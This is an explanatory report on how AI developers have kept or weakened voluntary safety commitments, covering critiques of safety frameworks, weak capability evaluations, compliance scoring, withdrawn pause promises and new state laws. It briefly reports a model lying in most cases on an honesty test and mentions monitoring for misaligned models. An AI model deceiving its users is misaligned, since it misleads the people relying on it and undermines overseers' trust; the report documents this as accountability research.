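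Stein-Perlman divided a framework into four parts: thresholds at which a model might be dangerous, tests of whether a model has reached them, a plan for responding, and accountability measures. He described a "maximally lazy" framework, which a company could publish without changing anything it did. Its thresholds would be vague or extremely high, and its tests would be poor or unspecified. The company would respond to danger by promising to make the model safe, and nobody would hold it to account. He thought such a framework would be little better than a bare promise to deploy AI safely, and that the new frameworks were "basically like that".

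Microsoft, for example, promised robust evaluation without specifying the tests, and planned to respond to dangerous capabilities with further review and mitigation. Stein-Perlman gave Meta some credit for suggesting, which it hadn't done before, that it wouldn't release the weights of a model it found to be dangerous. He considered parts of the older frameworks slightly better, but criticized OpenAI's as similarly vague and didn't think Google DeepMind's was really a commitment.

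A reader objected that xAI's draft gave concrete thresholds that weren't extremely high. Stein-Perlman conceded the point and apologized for his "sloppiness". He was still concerned about how xAI would show that its safeguards worked. If the company asked a list of dangerous questions to a model trained to refuse them, the model would probably refuse, and xAI would learn little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. He wanted a skilled red team to try to break the safeguards and either fail or need so much effort that the model was no help.

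xAI had said in the February draft that it planned to publish an updated version within three months. When it released Grok 4 in July, Stein-Perlman noted that more than five months had passed without the update. He wrote that xAI had tested the model for no dangerous capabilities and had no real safety plan. He also explained that he wrote little criticism of xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety that there was less to write about. The number of his complaints about a company is therefore a poor guide to how badly he thought it was doing.

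### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Stein-Perlman thought the report fitted earlier evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests for dangerous capabilities, ran them on weaker, unfinished versions of its models, and put less effort than it had promised into bringing out the models' abilities. He concluded that OpenAI was "breaking its commitments" and being deceptive about its practices.

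An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the reports of reduced testing weren't very fair. According to Okemwa's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, OpenAI also claimed to have improved its process by automating some tests. Automation could explain why testing took less time, but it doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI tested weaker versions of its models. An automated test of an unfinished model can also miss what the final model can do.

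Even so, Stein-Perlman doubted that detailed testing before release was the best thing to ask for. A company could instead run the slow, expensive tests once the model is finished, even if it releases the model before they are done. It would need to leave a safety margin and make its filters more sensitive in the first weeks, while it was less certain about the risk. He thought this might reduce misuse about as much while burdening the company less. OpenAI had instead chosen to test before release and, in his view, was doing it badly.

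He added that OpenAI's risk assessment was about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and that all three were better than any other company's.

A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. In his AI Lab Watch review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk of a misaligned model during internal use. But he found it "totally inadequate" and thought it wasn't much of a commitment because it mostly didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

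The new version also dropped the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, so OpenAI could skip those tests without breaking its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticized the change. Fine-tuned models are versions with extra training, for example to make them better at biology. Testing them can reveal what a model could do if someone trained it further.

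### Test reports that don't support their conclusions

By mid-2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that June, Stein-Perlman examined whether the results justified the companies' conclusions that their models were safe enough to release.

OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model were one of his examples. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't yet do so. On the first of the four tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing the point where it could no longer measure improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had dangerous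 capabilities, or at least didn't rule them out, and OpenAI hadn't explained why it concluded otherwise.

He also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version. But METR had earlier got 0.51 from that previous version on the same tasks, a gap ten times as large as the one Anthropic reported between the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for this but thought the company should explain it.

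A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. In practice, users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs.

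Stein-Perlman acknowledged cherry-picking his examples of bad elicitation, because companies don't publish enough for a systematic analysis. He added that a poor test doesn't mean a model is dangerous. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but the company's tests hadn't been good enough to show that.

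A report like this can still satisfy the White House promise, which requires companies to publish their safety evaluations but not to show that the results support their conclusions. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much the problem mattered. In the comments under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that good tests were better than nothing, but he didn't expect the results to much affect companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release.

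He was similarly lukewarm that August, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Stein-Perlman's first response was that Google hadn't necessarily broken a promise, because the commitment to report publicly on a model's capabilities doesn't say that the report must come out when the model is released.

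Another forum user replied that Google had published its report almost a month after release and confirmed that it gave the British institute access only after release. Stein-Perlman apologized for criticizing the letter without reading everything, and agreed that on balance Google hadn't fully complied. He added, "Maybe I just don't care much about these particular commitments."

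## Do other counts agree, and have the promises held?

Stein-Perlman looked at the promises he thought mattered and judged them by his own idea of good safety practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight White House promises for all 16 companies that signed them. Its simpler test was whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised.

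### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the White House text, which gave 480 cases to score. They accepted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and left out press reports, leaks and outside research. Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed the disagreements mainly on the vague wording of the promises and on how unevenly companies document their work.

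OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for all 16 companies is 54% in the paper's summary and 53.3% in its detailed results. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

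The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper also has a figure of 22.9% for the same promise. The difference is due to Palantir, which Wang and colleagues list among the eleven zeros in the text of the study's longer version but give full marks in a table. With Palantir at zero, the average is 16.7%.

The scoring could be lenient. On the indicator "Report safety evaluations", Amazon got the point because it had reported evaluating its model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It didn't matter how good the tests were or whether the results justified releasing the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got the same point, though Stein-Perlman later found that their test reports mostly didn't support their conclusions.

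Adobe scored zero on the same indicator, with the explanation "No relevant evidence found." It may have run safety tests without telling anyone, but it had promised to publish, so it still hadn't kept its promise.

A company's silence is weaker evidence of a broken promise when it concerns model weights, because the companies promised to protect the weights but not to describe how. Anthropic lost a point on limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they cover the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and that revealing too much about security could weaken it. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual security could be much better.

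Some companies also got points for promises that didn't apply to them. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because it made no models that produce either. Leaving out those four indicators changes its total only slightly, to 20 points out of 26, or 77%. The average for that promise changes more, from 92% across all 16 companies to 84% among the eight that made such models.

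The red-teaming scores fit what Stein-Perlman had found. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every risk the White House text names, and he had noticed that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for self-replication. The two assessments conflict on bounties. OpenAI got both points, but in July 2024 he had counted its program as a failure because it excluded issues with models. OpenAI could have changed the program in the five months before the study's cutoff, but a bounty can also earn the point for including "AI systems" without covering everything a model might do wrong.

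The researchers sometimes applied a stricter standard than the companies did. Meta counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise on sharing information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying that it covered its AI systems, and got no point. To make such claims easier to check, the researchers recommended that companies publish an account of what they have done for each promise, for instance six months after making it.

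### Who published a safety framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories after the February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. It compared each company's published policy with the parts of the Seoul promise, and announced in a press release that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

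Stein-Perlman reported that about half of the companies published a framework in time. The ten companies that failed included Meta and xAI, which had both published something, so the Midas Project required more than publication. It also found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, which is close to Stein-Perlman's view of the new frameworks. The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, and described them as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice.

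METR's count requires less judgment. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as companies that haven't published a safety framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute published new grades.

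METR also recorded what the twelve frameworks contain, without endorsing any of them. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the Seoul text, companies are to set thresholds and promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept within them, so only six of the twenty signatories had the main parts of the promise in writing at the end of 2025.

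### The promise to pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks.

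| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades cover safety practice in general, so a low grade doesn't mean a company broke a promise. The reviewers worked mostly from public information, and the institute couldn't verify what companies reported. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let customers download a model's weights and add their own safety controls. That objection may be fair for some grades, but Mistral had promised in Seoul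 to publish a framework and hadn't done so.

**Anthropic** has clearly weakened its promise. In February 2026 it replaced a promise to pause on its own with promises that depend on competitors, and its July 2026 policy keeps that change. An April revision clarified that it may also pause in other cases. Under the current text it "would strongly consider" doing so, which means it could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep the promise.

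Besides arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, it thought governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

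Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky raised a different problem, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said that under the old policy, there was enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force the company to slow down. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to pause can make a company's own tests less trustworthy.

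thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons, and Anthropic did both. However, the text's promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be contained has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could argue that each company sets its own thresholds, but it's hard to see how a company can keep that promise while declining to commit to a pause unless others meet certain conditions.

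**OpenAI**'s record is more mixed. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that its framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the same framework as requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Even with this room to adjust, OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, two months after the reviewers' evidence ended, when it thought its model Astra might be at that level. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra*.

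OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply earlier than the White House promises, which mostly concern public releases.

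**Google DeepMind** had promised less to begin with. In Stein-Perlman's notes from May 2024, its only promised response to a dangerous model was to make a plan. By February 2025 the company had also warned in its framework that it might not adopt the framework's measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. Google argued that some safeguards help society much less if only one company uses them, and Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but METR still counted the version it examined in December 2025 as having conditions for halting both development and deployment.

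**Meta** had made a firmer promise. In the version METR quoted in December 2025, Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has since backslid on this. Its reviewers credited Meta with describing the risks in more detail, but complained that it had narrowed which risks count and had not disclosed its thresholds. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell which test results would require Meta to stop.

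Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in 2026 that they support the option to slow or pause AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three would do so only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. This is similar to the conditional promise Stein-Perlman proposed in 2024. The institute notes that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

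### Disputes over rules still in force

A company can also leave a promise in place but interpret it narrowly. Gallagher describes three such cases, drawing on the Midas Project's tracking of safety policies.

The clearest case involves xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

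In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was among those who concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

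The same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

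These cases are harder to score than a missing framework. If the company's reading is right, it kept its promise, and no independent body can settle the question before release.

### Promises that became legal duties

State laws now require some of what the companies promised. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses whether its models have reached them. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days.

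New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require such audits.

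The laws correspond most closely to the Seoul promises to publish a framework and follow it. Companies still set their own thresholds. If a company's framework says it will test every new model before release for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, skipping the test breaks California law. A company that says only that it will consider testing can legally skip it. Promises such as the White House commitments to run bug bounties and advance safety research remain voluntary.

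Anthropic has kept its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic says it uses separate documents so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the worst risks rather than cover every legal obligation. But this also means that California doesn't require it to keep its more detailed promises, including those on outside review. Stein-Perlman had worried that publicly shaming companies for broken promises would lead them to promise less, and fines give them a similar incentive.

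SB 53's maximum fine is small, though, at $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites reports in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. She doubts that audits alone would help much either, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, which she thinks is easy to follow. The policy writer Dean Ball sees an advantage in letting companies decide what their safety frameworks contain, since the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

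The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January, so nobody can have enforced them yet. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is about how safe OpenAI's practices were, so a company could face it even if it had followed its published framework exactly.
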